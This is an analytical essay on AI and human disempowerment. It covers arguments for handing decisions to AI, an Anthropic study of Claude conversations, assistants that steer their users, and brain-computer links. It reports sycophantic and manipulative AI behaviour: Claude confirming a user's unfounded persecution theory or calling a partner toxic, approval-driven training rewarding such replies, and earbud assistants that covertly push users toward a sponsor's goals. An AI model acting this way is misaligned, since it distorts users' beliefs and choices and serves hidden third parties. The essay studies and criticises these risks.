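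Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raised the question of speed in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how soon it affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. If they are right, the unemployment ministry's ten-year transition might take thirty years, giving parliament several elections in which to interfere. They want to use the time to reform institutions. A slower transition would allow such reform but not guarantee it. A loss of influence over thirty years is also easier to get used to, and by the end few staff would remember how the ministry worked without AI.

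### The case for handing over

Some people publicly defend the view that Axios attributed to unnamed Anthropic staff. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because it could be wiser, kinder and faster than people. The writer worries less that people will lose control than that they will keep it and lock in the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century. Past generations were confident that slavery was acceptable, and the writer thinks ours is probably wrong about something too.

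Bentham's Bulldog would hand decisions to AI systems only after they met six conditions. There would have to be strong evidence that they were not scheming. They would need stable preferences, great intelligence, a talent for moral philosophy and a continued willingness to change their values for good reasons. They would also need a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. One way to complete the handover would be to give AI systems political rights, after which they would outvote people because there would be more of them. People might keep control of the resources near Earth while AI decided what to do with the rest of space.

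The essay compares handing decisions to AI with representative democracy, in which voters already hand power to others. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, while none of the six conditions lets people take decisions back. The author does require the AI to be willing to change its mind, though the AI would judge whether the reasons were good enough. A record of running companies well is also limited evidence, because a company that fails can close and its customers can go elsewhere.

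The argument is strongest for people who think good decisions are all that matters in a government. Amodei challenges that premise with his comparison to autocracy. Anyone who thinks people have a right to govern themselves, and to make some mistakes, can accept everything Bentham's Bulldog expects of future AI and still oppose handing decisions to it.

### Giving up judgement in conversation

People can also hand over decisions about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers looked for signs of this. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team considered a person disempowered to the extent that she had false beliefs about her situation, made value judgements that were not really her own, or acted against her own values.

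The team used AI to classify about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, so nobody had to read private chats. They were looking for conversations that could plausibly distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions.

| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's unfounded theory that people are persecuting him | About 1 in 1,300 |
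| Value judgements | Claude declares a user's partner toxic after hearing one side | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude writes a whole message to a partner, and the user sends it unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In most of these conversations, users asked what to do, often repeatedly, and accepted the answer without Claude pushing them towards anything.

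These rates are per conversation. If the most common severe kind were spread evenly across users, someone with 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance of at least one such conversation in that time. The cases are probably concentrated among people who are already isolated or in distress, so most users would have a lower risk than that and a few would have a much higher one. The study measures the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards. The exceptions include users who sent a message Claude had written and then regretted that it didn't sound like them.

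Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trains models on users' approval could therefore reward such conversations, just as a tired programmer's approval could reward an agent for a reassuring summary. These conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why.

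A later Anthropic study followed 2,000 Claude users for six months. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, their sense of their own capabilities dipped slightly, especially among young adults. How much they used Claude had no clear link with their wellbeing, but people who saw AI as extending their abilities tended to report higher wellbeing than those who felt resigned to it. The study was observational, so it can't show that Claude caused the dip or that a better attitude would prevent it.

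### An assistant that steers its user

In these conversations, the user usually started the handover. Louis Rosenberg, a virtual reality pioneer, worries about assistants that start it themselves. Rosenberg (2026) rejects the common remark that AI is "just a tool". A tool such as a bicycle makes its rider faster, but the rider does all the steering. A conversational assistant also acts on its user, observes how she reacts and adjusts what it tells her next. He calls such an assistant a prosthetic, and expects people to wear it in glasses or earbuds that see and hear whatever they do.

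The mechanism is the feedback loop that Wiener studied. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off until the room reaches the chosen setting. In Rosenberg's loop, the user takes the place of the room, and somebody else may have chosen the setting. Suppose a gym pays the maker of an earbud assistant for new members. The assistant mentions the gym when its user is out of breath on the stairs, and she ignores it. It tries again after she complains about her sleep, and she asks a question. Within a month it has learned which worry persuades her to join. She may believe that joining was her own idea and may even be glad she did.

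Rosenberg presents no measurements, but experiments support part of his argument. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with AI models. Conversations changed their opinions considerably more than written messages did, which fits Rosenberg's claim that interaction matters. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little, which counts against the most alarming version of his claim, although a short political chat is very different from using an earbud that has listened to its wearer for a year.

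Rosenberg would forbid assistants from trying to talk people into anything they haven't asked for help with, require them to reveal when they are speaking for a sponsor, and perhaps ban advertising in conversation altogether. Disclosure is the easiest to enforce. The rule against unrequested persuasion is harder, because a good assistant should sometimes argue with its user, for example when she is about to drive home drunk. Rosenberg's concern also raises a new problem for the assumption that people set the goals. The gym's customer directs her assistant all day and it follows her instructions faithfully, but one of the goals she gives it came from the gym.

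### Linking brains to computers

Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". He proposes a literal form of augmentation, linking people's brains to computers to make them more capable. Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, argues that people with phones are already partly machine, but that information leaves the brain too slowly through thumbs and speech. He thinks a faster connection would let people keep up. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister question this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimate that people type, play games and make other deliberate choices at only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in vastly more. If thinking itself is that slow, most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused.

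Current implants restore abilities that people have lost. Neuralink had 21 trial participants by January 2026, and people with paralysis have used its implant to move a cursor by thought. In a separate trial, published in 2024, a man who could barely speak because of motor neurone disease used an implant to produce about 32 words a minute with 97.5% accuracy. That changed his life, but it is still much slower than ordinary conversation, which is about 150 words a minute. Research on whether users feel in control is fairly reassuring. Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2021) trained people to move a robotic hand using brain signals recorded through the scalp. Not moving their bodies did not seem to weaken participants' sense of agency, but poor control of the hand did.

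A feeling of control can be misleading, however, if software improves the results by making more of the choices. In a 2025 experiment by Johnathan Lee and colleagues, an AI "copilot" guessed what a paralysed man wanted to do from his brain signals and the scene in front of him. With its help, he hit nearly four times as many targets with a cursor and could move blocks with a robotic arm, which he could not do without it. This clearly helps when the goal is to pick up a block and he can see at once whether the guess was right. If Musk's link connected a person to a superintelligence, the machine would do nearly all the thinking and would have to guess her wishes in matters she could not follow. She might experience its conclusions as her own ideas, and would then have no separate opinion to give her a reason to overrule it.
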